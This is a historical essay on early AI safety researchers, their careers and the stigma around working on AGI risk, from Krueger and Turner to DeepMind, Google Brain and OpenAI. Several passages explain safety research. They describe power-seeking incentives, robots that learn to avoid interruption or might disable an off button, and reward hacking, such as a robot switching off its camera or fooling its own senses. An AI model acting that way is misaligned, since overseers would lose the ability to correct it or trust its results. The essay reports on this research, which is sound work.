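Steinhardt and Liang also helped organise two workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". The first was at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York in June 2016, and the second was at NIPS in Barcelona that December, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley also helped organise. The workshops were about when a system that has worked well in the past will continue to do so, and how to deploy machines safely on a scale that makes human monitoring difficult.

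A workshop is a modest achievement, since big conferences host dozens and judge their papers less strictly than those in the main programme. But the safety workshops let people interested in the subject meet at the conferences that mattered for their careers. A student in a department with no safety group could submit a paper, list it on a CV and find out who else was working on similar things. Krueger thought these meetings gave the subject some legitimacy, and remembers the first as a workshop on "AI safety".

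The organisers had chosen the word "reliable", which would not alarm anyone. Steinhardt probably chose it because it described the papers he hoped to receive. Most people who work on making machine learning reliable do not do it for fear of superintelligence, and he wanted them to come. He was hardly using safe language to conceal an unpopular motive, as some other researchers had, because he had written publicly about long-term safety under his own name a year before.

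Steinhardt joined Berkeley's faculty in 2019 and supervised PhD students there, including Dan Hendrycks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt co-authored, set out an agenda for the whole subject and argued that safety should be a leading priority for machine learning. Krueger had been unable to find a supervisor of this kind in 2013. Open Philanthropy later gave Krueger's old laboratory $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI led by Steinhardt. In 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

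Steinhardt's interest in long-term safety does not appear to have hurt his career. He may have had disappointments he never mentioned, and a student with two national fellowships, a supervisor like Liang and an obvious gift for mathematics would probably have done well in almost any branch of the field. His career still shows that a department could hire someone who had been open about this interest since his student days, provided that he also did work that statisticians and computer scientists admired.

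### Alex Turner's change of topic

Turner was in the second year of his PhD at Oregon State, researching molecules, when essays he read online convinced him that advanced AI was dangerous. A few weeks later he saw an advertisement for a summer internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The center asked for a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. He had neither, and had not yet read any results in AI safety, but he applied anyway to find out what he was missing.

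Turner began with the 29-page *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and picked the problem of side effects, the damage that a machine may do to things its designers forgot to mention. After about twenty minutes he had an idea, which he called whitelist learning. The machine would learn from examples of changes that people accept, such as a closed door becoming an open one, and lose points for causing any kind of change not on the list, such as a whole vase becoming a broken one. The designers would not need to think of everything that could go wrong, but the machine would also avoid harmless changes that nobody had included. Turner assumed that an idea that had come so easily must be worthless and tried hard to break it with experiments, but the results supported it.

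He began to think about leaving his laboratory when Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking, asked him why he was working on molecules if he believed all this. He told her he doubted he could do anything about it. It took him another week to admit that he was doing the wrong work and would be doing it for four more years unless he changed something.

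He knew that his adviser did not think it important to prepare safety measures for more advanced AI, and he expected no support for a change of topic. If he left, he would give up a paid research position with no promise of money after the summer. If no other professor wanted a student with his interests, he might have to abandon the PhD or take on tens of thousands of dollars of debt. He also feared that he was wrong, because he thought most graduate students who have this kind of disagreement with an adviser turn out to be mistaken and regret it.

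Then the Berkeley centre accepted him. He still prepared thoroughly for the conversation, consulting friends, his university's confidential advice service and safety researchers in several countries. He also imagined that the move had proved a disaster a year later, and asked himself why.

Turner's adviser argued against the decision and against alignment research in general, but did not take it personally and accepted that the choice was Turner's. Turner found a new supervisor in the same department, Prasad Tadepalli, who worked on reinforcement learning. He spent the summer with Hadfield-Menell, extending his own proposal and a method called inverse reward design. That method treats the score designers give a robot as a clue to what they wanted in the situations they had thought about, so the robot becomes cautious when it meets something they had not considered.

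Turner wrote that he had overcome "significant institutional pressure" but did not explain what it was, so it may have involved more than one civil disagreement. Another student replied that his case had been easier because his advisers were mathematicians and had no opinion about AI safety. This suggests that a student could work on AI safety under a supervisor who did not believe in the subject but was willing to leave him alone.

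Some of Turner's fears were out of date. He worried that no professor would be receptive, but Tom Dietterich, who had taken a safety grant and welcomed others as president of AAAI, worked at his university. Turner had also found that 1,273 AI researchers had endorsed a set of principles published by the Future of Life Institute, and he reassured his readers that anyone concerned about AI was "not on the fringe". In 2013 Krueger would have struggled to find a dozen researchers who shared his concern. Turner was still nearly as frightened as Krueger had been, and he had much more to lose, because he would have to leave his laboratory, while Krueger had only had to speak up in his.

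Safety donors supplied the money Turner had been afraid of losing. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in 2019 towards a thesis on AI that pursues its goals mildly and lets people correct it. The Berkeley centre and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, also helped fund his best-known paper.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" was accepted in 2021 by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In a simple example, a machine can shut down, or it can stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. If someone picks its goal at random, without favouring any of the four outcomes, shutdown will be the best outcome only one time in four. Staying on will be better the other three times, because it leaves the machine more outcomes to choose from. Turner and his co-authors proved more general results of this kind. Developers do not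 choose goals at random, so little can be concluded from the theorems about any particular machine. Turner finished his PhD in 2022 and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

### Feared and actual costs

Turner expected the most harm and suffered the most, though far less than he expected. His career losses were a supervisor and a paid position, but he chose to give them up, and a student who switched from studying molecules to computer vision would have lost them too. Krueger had been unsure how his colleagues would react, and they reacted badly, for longer than he could have foreseen. He lost some dignity but apparently no work. There is no record that Steinhardt feared or suffered any harm.

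Three good outcomes are weak evidence about the risk. If each student who made such a choice had a one in five chance of serious career damage, all three would escape it 51 per cent of the time. Even if the risk were one in two, all three would escape one time in eight. Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further, as Krueger is known because he became a professor who talks to newspapers and parliaments.

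Turner's story is more useful as evidence about fear. He had strong convictions, a promising idea and a habit of examining his own motives, but he still needed several weeks, an invitation from Berkeley and advice from around the world before he would tell his adviser what he wanted to do. He might well have stayed with his work on molecules if the centre had turned him down. He would then have been one of the researchers whom the weak version of the stigma explanation describes, and nobody would have heard about it. However, his fear was mostly about money and crossing one person, and he doesn't seem to have worried much about what the rest of the field would think of him.

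### Substitutes for a safety group

All three had a supervisor who tolerated their interest in safety, though Turner had to change supervisors to find one. They differed in how much they could rely on ordinary research for support. Krueger's work on deep learning funded him and gave him papers to publish while he argued about extinction risk in his spare time. Steinhardt could describe his research as either ordinary machine learning or safety, and he could have kept his fellowships if he had changed topics. Turner gave up his other subject and wrote a thesis openly about the dangers of advanced AI, so he depended on donors who cared about those dangers.

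Turner's route was barely available in 2013, because the Berkeley centre that offered him a summer did not yet exist and the fund that supported him had not opened. A student who wanted to work only on AI safety would have had to find a supervisor willing to pay for it with money meant for something else. Krueger did not try this. His approach was less risky but slow, and it meant that he spent much of his time as a student on other problems, although he was one of the few people in deep learning who were seriously worried about human extinction.

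## Shane Legg and the safety researchers at DeepMind

Krueger, Steinhardt and Turner each needed a professor who would tolerate their interest in safety. At DeepMind, researchers had to convince Shane Legg, the chief scientist, who had been worried about AGI since before the company existed. Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company hired its first safety researcher in about 2013, two years before the open letter on beneficial AI and three years before Berkeley opened its centre.

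### Legg before DeepMind

Legg, a New Zealander, was a software engineer in about 2001 when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. As he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Any program that could use more of them would become increasingly valuable, so somebody would probably find one. He also worked out that by the 2020s people should be able to train a program on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He concluded that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, and has kept to that forecast since.

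In 2002 Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence". His former boss, Ben Goertzel, wanted to write a book about the old ambition of building a thinking machine. At the time, a typical AI program did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and Legg suggested putting the word "general" in the name. In StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast transcript, he recalls meaning it as the name of a field of study. Neither man knew that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997.

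A year later Legg went back to university to learn more about AI. He did a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learning machine. AIXI starts with every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then uses these programs to predict the results of every possible sequence of actions, and chooses the sequence with the highest expected reward.

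Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI gives the first program a probability of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent. If opening a door would earn 10 points under the first program and lose 50 under the second, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 points, so AIXI would leave the door shut.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but Hutter's students could prove theorems about it. This let them study a superintelligent machine years before anyone had built a modestly intelligent one. Legg's thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", used the same idea to define intelligence as how well a machine performs across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. He told Patel that the definition has an unsolved problem, because an environment's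 simplicity depends on the kind of computer used to describe it.

Legg's thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, the organisation Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. The prize came from people who already took the subject seriously, and it would not have impressed many computer science departments. Legg still found a postdoctoral position at University College London, where he met Hassabis in 2009.

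### Ridicule of AGI and ridicule of safety

In 2022 Legg said in *DeepMind: The Podcast* that the notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier. Several times, he said, researchers had rolled their eyes at him and walked away. According to TIME, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who dismissed his AGI forecast, and Legg says both thought he was "pretty crazy". They changed their minds in 2023.

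These researchers were mocking the belief that AGI might arrive soon. Legg wanted to build it, and they treated him much as Krueger's colleagues in Montreal treated a student who was afraid of it. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has no reason to respect a plan to build it or a plan to make it safe. Percy Liang, by contrast, worked on the safety of ordinary machine learning systems without having to mention AGI, and his career went smoothly. The three cases suggest that AGI was more disreputable than safety.

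If so, the stigma should have discouraged people from trying to build AGI as well as from trying to make it safe. Comparing safety researchers only with people in ordinary machine learning would then make a penalty for working on AGI look like a penalty for working on safety.

But people who wanted to build AGI could answer the mockery by showing sceptics a working program, as DeepMind did with one that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen, and then with AlphaGo. Safety researchers had nothing comparable to show, because the machine they worried about did not exist yet. They also had to deal with colleagues who, as Russell had found, took any warning as an attack on their field, a charge nobody could make against Legg for trying to build AI.

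Some of the researchers who had once dismissed Legg applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. They may have changed their minds about AGI, or they may have wanted well-paid work at a famous laboratory. Legg doesn't say how many applied, and these are the cases he would be most likely to remember.

In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease. He thought the biggest obstacle to reducing the risk was cultural rather than financial, and that serious study of it would remain on the fringe until people believed they might live to see human-level AI. His remarks, made at the time rather than in hindsight, support the idea that AI safety had low standing because AGI did.

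In the same interview he gave another reason why so few people worked on safety. Nobody knew how AGI would work, so he thought any abstract analysis of how to make it safe would be shaky, although some theoretical questions were worth pursuing. Even someone who thought AI might cause human extinction could therefore have decided to work on building it first, for reasons unrelated to reputation.

### How the company protected safety work

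University researchers depend on other academics to accept papers, award grants and offer jobs, but DeepMind's three founders could decide for themselves whom to hire and what to fund. One of them, Shane Legg, wanted safety research. Their early backers included Peter Thiel, a technology investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to research on existential risk.

DeepMind was still a small start-up, however, and might have failed. Edge's short biography *Shane Legg* dates Google's purchase of the company to 2014. From then on, safety researchers there had a rich employer as well as a sympathetic founder, and could earn an industry salary for work that few universities would have funded.

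When Legg interviewed job applicants, he would talk about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might bring, to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Scoffing at the subject would have counted against an applicant at DeepMind, though it might have pleased an academic hiring committee. Legg was testing for open-mindedness, so someone who thought AGI would be wonderful could pass as easily as someone who feared it. Lila Ibrahim, later the company's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had left her worried about her children's future.

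DeepMind also tested ability in more conventional ways. In *#23*, an episode of the careers podcast 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Jan Leike, one of DeepMind's first safety researchers, said that applicants usually took a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. His own case was unusual because the safety team was very small when he applied, and all three founders interviewed him.

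The boom in machine learning gave safety researchers further protection, independent of DeepMind. Leike said in the same interview that anyone with a PhD in machine learning would easily find a comfortable, well-paid job if safety research did not work out. So by 2018, more obviously than in 2013, a safety researcher with this training was risking a few years of work but probably not a career.

### A part-time recruit

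Legg told Patel that it was "always really hard" to hire people for AGI safety, especially at first. He said that his first recruit, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would only work on it part-time. The man, whom Legg did not name, was concerned that giving up all his work on making AI systems more capable might hurt his career.

This is close to the weak version of the stigma explanation. It is also surprising, because the man had a founder's support and a salary, and his name was already on safety papers. He can't have been very worried about being associated with the subject, and it seems more likely that he worried about having no other work to show. If DeepMind had closed, he would have needed a job from people who cared about capabilities, and a long gap in that work would have hurt him whether or not they thought AI safety was silly. Anyone who specialises in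 something that only one or two employers want takes a similar risk.

Our only source for this is Legg's own account from about a decade later, and he may have simplified the man's reasons. But a count of who entered the field and who stayed out can easily miss this effect of fear. The recruit counts as an entrant, even though he spent less of his working time on AI safety because he feared for his career.

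DeepMind did not hire anyone to work on safety for roughly its first three years. Legg has claimed that the company "always had an AGI safety group", but in those years the group can hardly have been more than Legg himself and whoever he could interest.

### Hutter's students and other recruits

In November 2017, eight people at DeepMind or connected with it published *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Its author list is a useful record of who was working on safety there before 2018, because it was drawn up before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. The table covers six of the eight. The careers of the other two, Miljan Martic and Andrew Lefrancq, are harder to trace.

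| Researcher | Doctorate | Before joining DeepMind | Latest post or work known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Lugano, under Hutter | Postdoc at University College London | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Laurent Orseau | France, 2007 | Associate professor at AgroParisTech | Papers on search and prediction |
| Jan Leike | Australian National University, under Hutter | Postdoc at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Anthropic, from 2024 |
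| Victoria Krakovna | Harvard, in statistics | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute as a student | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Tom Everitt | Australian National University, under Hutter | Still a student when he co-wrote the paper | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Pedro Ortega | Cambridge, in machine learning | Postdocs in Britain, Germany and Israel | Led a safety analysis team at DeepMind, then vice-president for research at Kosen Labs |

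Three of the eight authors had studied under Hutter, who had moved to Canberra, and a fourth, Orseau, worked on machines like AIXI. Legg recruited Hutter to DeepMind as a senior research scientist in 2019. Hutter treated AGI as a normal thesis subject, which very few professors would have done. His students did not have to keep quiet about it, as Krueger did at first, or change supervisors, as Turner did.

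This training would have done little for an ordinary academic career, because most departments had no use for theorems about a machine that nobody could build. Legg had the same training, so he could judge the work, and he had another reason to trust the people who did it. The concentration of Hutter's students therefore fits the stigma explanation's prediction that early entrants came from protected positions, but it also fits the common habit of hiring people whose work one understands.

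Orseau already had a secure job. MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) introduces him as a *maître de conférences* at AgroParisTech, a post that is normally permanent in France. AgroParisTech specialises in agriculture and the life sciences, which seems an odd place for someone who wanted a practical theory of AGI. Computer science departments may not have wanted him, or he may have been happy with a steady salary and freedom to think. He and his co-author, Mark Ring, had won two prizes at the small annual conference on AGI, in 2011 and 2012, though these carried little weight outside the circle of people who worked on AGI.

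Krakovna and Ortega came to DeepMind's safety work from outside Hutter's group. Krakovna was perhaps the most openly committed to AI safety of the early recruits, because she had helped found the Future of Life Institute before finishing her PhD. Even if this hurt her prospects elsewhere, it did not deter DeepMind from hiring her. Her MATS page lists her current interests as deception by AI systems and how to control them, and her earlier interests as side effects and incentives for AI systems to seek power.

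### From AIXI to experiments

Leike became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, while working on software verification during his master's degree and reading about career choices online. Deep learning had barely begun to succeed, and nobody knew how AGI would be built. He chose to work on AIXI because he wanted something general and "more timeless", as he said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

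In his thesis, Leike showed that AIXI, which is supposed to be the ideal learner, is not the best in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on the same arbitrary choice of computer that had been a problem for Legg's definition of intelligence. He also worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the case of several such machines in the same world. AIXI is designed on the assumption that a computer program could produce everything around it, but no program can produce AIXI, so it cannot correctly predict another machine like itself. Leike and his co-authors described a variant that can learn to do so.

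By the time he finished, DeepMind's results on Atari games and Go had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was "going somewhere", and he decided to work on it. His training was then a handicap, because hardly any theory explained why those programs worked. He later thought he had been wrong to get lost in technical details that mattered for publishing papers on AIXI but taught him little about real machines. Starting early had put him at a disadvantage because the technology developed in a different direction from the one he had prepared for, not because of his colleagues' opinions.

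Two papers show the same move from theory to experiment. In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute presented *Safely Interruptible Agents* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected machine learning meeting. The paper is about a robot that people sometimes have to stop, and that may learn from these interruptions to avoid them.

In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a higher reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it indoors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sorting is worth 2 points and a completed trip outside is worth 3, while an interrupted trip is worth nothing. There are two common ways for the robot to learn:

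- **Sarsa** values an action partly by what the robot actually did next. It counts the interruptions, values going outside at 1.5 points on average, and so learns to stay indoors.
- **Q-learning** values an action by the best thing the robot could have done next. It ignores the fact that somebody carried the robot away, still values going outside at 3 points, and keeps going out.

The interruptions have changed what the first robot learns about its task. Staying indoors is harmless, but a more capable machine that learned this way might find that it could get more reward by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also proved that even an ideal machine of the kind Hutter studied could be made safely interruptible if its environment is deterministic.

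*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned eight safety problems into simple games in which a program moves around a small board. Each game has a score that the program tries to raise, and some have a second, hidden score for what the designers really want. In one game, the program earns points for every tomato that appears to be watered. It can water the plants, or it can step onto a square with a bucket, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to it. The hidden score counts only the tomatoes that really are watered. Orseau and Ring had studied a similar problem in theory in 2011, asking whether an ideal machine would fool its own senses if it could. The paper tested two of the best learning programs of the time, and neither could solve the eight games satisfactorily.

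The team released this paper as a preprint. By then Leike had also worked with researchers at OpenAI on teaching machines from human preferences. He told the Future of Life Institute that the board games were mainly useful for illustrating the problems, and that he wanted harder and better tests because a good test would help people's careers. Once researchers accept a test, anyone who improves on the best score can publish the result or use it to get a job. ImageNet had been such a test for image recognition. With a similar test for safety, a student could impress an employer who had no interest in extinction by doing something that everyone agreed was difficult.

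These researchers did not tone down their descriptions of their work, although the stigma explanation predicts that they would. The 2016 paper refers to pressing a "big red button", and the 2017 paper has "AI safety" in its title. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he worked on making AGI safe. But he disliked the term "AI safety", which he said the field was "unfortunately stuck with", because it seemed to imply that other AI research was unsafe. Colleagues at DeepMind might well have taken offence at this implication, and a new safety team needed their help.

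### Safety researchers among their colleagues

In 2018 Wiblin asked Leike what the biggest downside of his career path was. "I have a lot of work to do," he replied. The team was still small, and he had to stop himself from attempting everything that needed doing. He thought money was much less scarce than people who had the right training and were excited about safety. As an employee hoping to attract applicants, he was unlikely to dwell on slights from colleagues, but he could easily have mentioned other downsides when asked.

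A year later he was leading one of three technical teams working on AGI safety. His team worked on how machines could learn what users want, another studied machines' incentives, and the third examined how existing programs make decisions. The work grew, whether or not capability researchers looked down on it.

Leike described the machine learning and long-term safety communities as historically "somewhat disjoined", and he partly blamed the safety community. He said its early arguments had been very high-level and almost philosophical, and too much of its writing was vague blog posts that were hard to criticise or build on. He wanted safety researchers to learn the vocabulary of machine learning and publish at its conferences.

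Rohin Shah, who joined DeepMind after his PhD at Berkeley, told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *#154*, that machine learning researchers are "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments". Theories of neural networks have often failed to predict the results of experiments, so researchers prefer experimental evidence. They would have been as suspicious of an argument about superintelligence as of any other theory. Someone making such an argument could easily have mistaken this suspicion for contempt, and some of it may have been contempt.

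Shah also said that attitudes at DeepMind were changing in early 2023, as AI advanced quickly. Some colleagues had seen the company as a place to do interesting machine learning and had not thought much about AGI. Now it felt real to them, and they had become "a little bit more receptive" to arguments about risk, which he found fairly vindicating. His account suggests that many had previously been indifferent, much like the strangers Krueger met at conferences. It is remarkable that researchers could ignore AGI at a company founded to build it. According to TIME, about 600 people, roughly a quarter of the staff, joined an internal group that Legg started for employees passionate about AGI.

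This indifference limited the safety researchers' influence more than their careers. Shah was leading one of two safety teams in 2023 and spent much of his time trying to make alignment one of DeepMind's main priorities, which would not have been necessary if his colleagues had already agreed. Leike moved to OpenAI and, according to 80,000 Hours, was its head of alignment by 2021, so his years at DeepMind had not made him hard to employ. Orseau seems to have moved back towards general AI research. The bibliography *Laurent Orseau* lists at least 47 papers from 2005 to 2025, and the recent ones are mostly about search and prediction. The part-time recruit of 2013 had worried that working on safety would make such a return difficult, but Orseau was still publishing at leading conferences in 2024. Legg did not name the recruit, so we can't tell whether the fear was justified in his own case.

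The company's reasons for wanting safety research had also changed by 2023. Shah said that DeepMind could already build models that could do many useful things, but getting them to behave well had become the main obstacle to turning them into products. This made his team's work useful to colleagues who had never worried about extinction.

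## Safety researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI

DeepMind had a founder who wanted safety research, but at Google Brain, Google's own deep learning group in California, the people who wanted it had to win over their colleagues first. Chris Olah, a researcher there, talked to 20 colleagues to build support for publishing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper came out in June 2016, when OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, was six months old. Four of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI then or later.

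### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Olah wrote the paper with Dario Amodei and Dan Mané, also of Google Brain, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and John Schulman of OpenAI. Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Amodei and colleagues described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

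- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. It could ask people about every object, but then they might as well clean the office themselves.
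- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

Researchers had already studied parts of this, but in separate areas of research and often for a single application. The paper drew on 170 earlier works, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), and suggested experiments that a student could start immediately.

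Side effects had received the least attention. Designers could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but it would then also stop people from moving the furniture. They could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They could also limit the robot's power, using a standard measure of how many different outcomes it can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts for very little, because it has only two settings. A robot limited in this way might also smash the vase now to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

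Distributional shift was more familiar, and statisticians had partial solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser come from American speakers and 10 per cent from Indian speakers. The program gets 4 per cent of the Americans' words wrong and 30 per cent of the Indians', an average error of 6.6 per cent. If half its customers are Indian, the average will rise to 17 per cent. Engineers who know the new proportions can predict this by counting each Indian recording five times (50 ÷ 10) and each American one 0.56 times (50 ÷ 90). The method assumes that a given sound stands for the same word in the training recordings and in the new customers' speech, which nobody can check without transcripts from those customers. Amodei had seen such failures in his own work on speech recognition.

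"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. It says that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. It lists Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under the heading "Futurist Community", separate from machine learning. The conclusion calls small accidents a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge". Neither the introduction nor the conclusion mentions extinction.

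### Why the authors wrote it that way

In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AGI, if badly handled, could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this outcome likely, and guessed that there was perhaps a better than even chance that safety would turn out to be manageable. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

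So the paper was milder than its lead author's opinions, as the stigma explanation predicts. He gave two reasons. First, nobody could experiment on AGI because nobody could build it, so he wanted a similar problem that researchers could test on existing systems. Second, he thought that machine learning researchers largely took AI safety to mean a fear that machines would turn on their creators, or worried that anyone who discussed it would feed that fear. He did not want "every other word we say being AGI".

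In a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Olah and Amodei later helped to start, a speaker who must be Olah described "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously at the time. The plan was to collect problems that researchers already agreed were reasonable, and to find credible authors at several institutions who would put their names to them. He now thinks that the list has not held up very well, but that the paper mattered as a way to build consensus.

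This is the clearest admission by any early entrant that the wording was meant to overcome colleagues' distaste. The authors seem to have chosen mild language to attract recruits rather than to protect themselves. A researcher who is afraid of being associated with a subject does not visit 20 colleagues to promote it. The paper also cites Christiano's blog on controlling AI and Steinhardt's essay on long-term safety, so a suspicious reader could have found out within minutes what two of its authors believed.

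Another founder in the conversation, apparently the physicist Jared Kaplan, remembered AI researchers as "psychologically damaged by the AI winter". He thought they had learned to distrust ambitious ideas, and that people had to believe AI could become very powerful before they would care about safety. This fits Shane Legg's experience that colleagues mocked the idea of AGI itself. Amodei was also a physicist by training, with a PhD from Princeton. By his own account, he had been in the machine learning community for only about a year and a half, so he had had little time to absorb its taboos and had less of a reputation there to lose.

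The reception was better than Amodei had expected. He told Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, that the AI community had been "extremely positive". Even the sceptic Oren Etzioni told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". When Baum, who ran a small institute on global catastrophes, asked whether anyone had objected that researchers should simply make AI more capable, Amodei could not remember anyone saying so. Some colleagues thought safety was somebody else's job, but he did not mind, since research depends on specialisation.

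He was talking to the Future of Life Institute two months after publication, when he had good reason to sound cheerful. But the paper thanks Google Brain for encouraging its publication, which supports his account. The good reception is still weak evidence of how colleagues would have treated a paper on extinction. That summer, Conn watched four White House symposia on AI, where many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

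### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Schulman and several others. The nonprofit had about $1 billion to spend and intended to build AGI and spread the benefits widely.

OpenAI's founders say that people thought they were mad. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him, and Fortune (2025) reports his view that pursuing it could ruin a career. He has also recalled that an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory privately messaged reporters that OpenAI's researchers were not very good and that talk of AGI was ridiculous.

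The people who avoided Altman nearly fit the weak version of the stigma explanation, because they feared being associated with him, but their fear came from the plan to build AGI. In a talk published by The Singju Post, Altman said the founders came very close to not starting OpenAI, partly because AGI sounded crazy. He also gave two ordinary reasons: there were plenty of promising start-ups to work on instead, and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. Altman was not a researcher, however, and founders of successful companies tend to enjoy recalling how unlikely success once seemed.

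Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to create AlexNet, became OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei joined in July 2016, and Christiano soon followed. In mid-2017 they were the only members of the safety team, in a staff of about 55, and a third person was due to start within weeks. Amodei told Wiblin that most of the staff thought safety was worth considering, but that many doubted whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng had expressed the same doubt in public. The OpenAI staff who shared it believed in AGI and had nothing against their safety colleagues.

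In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, one speaker, probably the software engineer Tom Brown, remembers asking all his advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety. Some told him he would have to be very good at decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, and he did not think he was. Others did not expect AI to become very powerful. He hesitated for six months, until OpenAI told him that safety research needed engineers. The lack of a job that suited his skills had held him back, and he does not mention being afraid of what people would think.

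### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. This was nearly six times what it gave the professors at Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal that year. OpenAI had asked for safety research funding, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee safety and governance, and he planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

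The donor wanted influence more than any particular research. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if AI transformed society within twenty years. It also hoped to increase the "legitimacy" of safety work and improve the career options of people who wanted to do it, which suggests it thought the subject did not yet have enough legitimacy.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticised the arrangement soon afterwards. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly gaining an endorsement, because a donor known for its concern about AI risk now supported a company-like laboratory that was trying to build AGI. Most of the money presumably paid for ordinary AI research, since few of the staff worked on safety.

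The grant also shows how personal the protection was. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two safety researchers at OpenAI therefore had an employer that wanted their work and close personal ties to a major donor, which few other researchers could have arranged. If the early entrants had depended on such ties, a student without them might reasonably have concluded that the subject was too risky, whatever the field thought of it.

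### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

In June 2017 Amodei, Christiano and Brown published a paper with three researchers at DeepMind, including Legg and Jan Leike. It dealt with scalable oversight and reward hacking. A reinforcement learning program learns by trying to increase a score, which is easy to define for a game such as chess. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. Having people score every attempt would be impractical, because such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

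Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this by training a second program to predict what a person would like:

1. The learning program moves a simulated robot, more or less at random to begin with.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
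3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people prefer.
4. The learning program practises to increase the predicted score. This produces new clips, and the person compares some of those.

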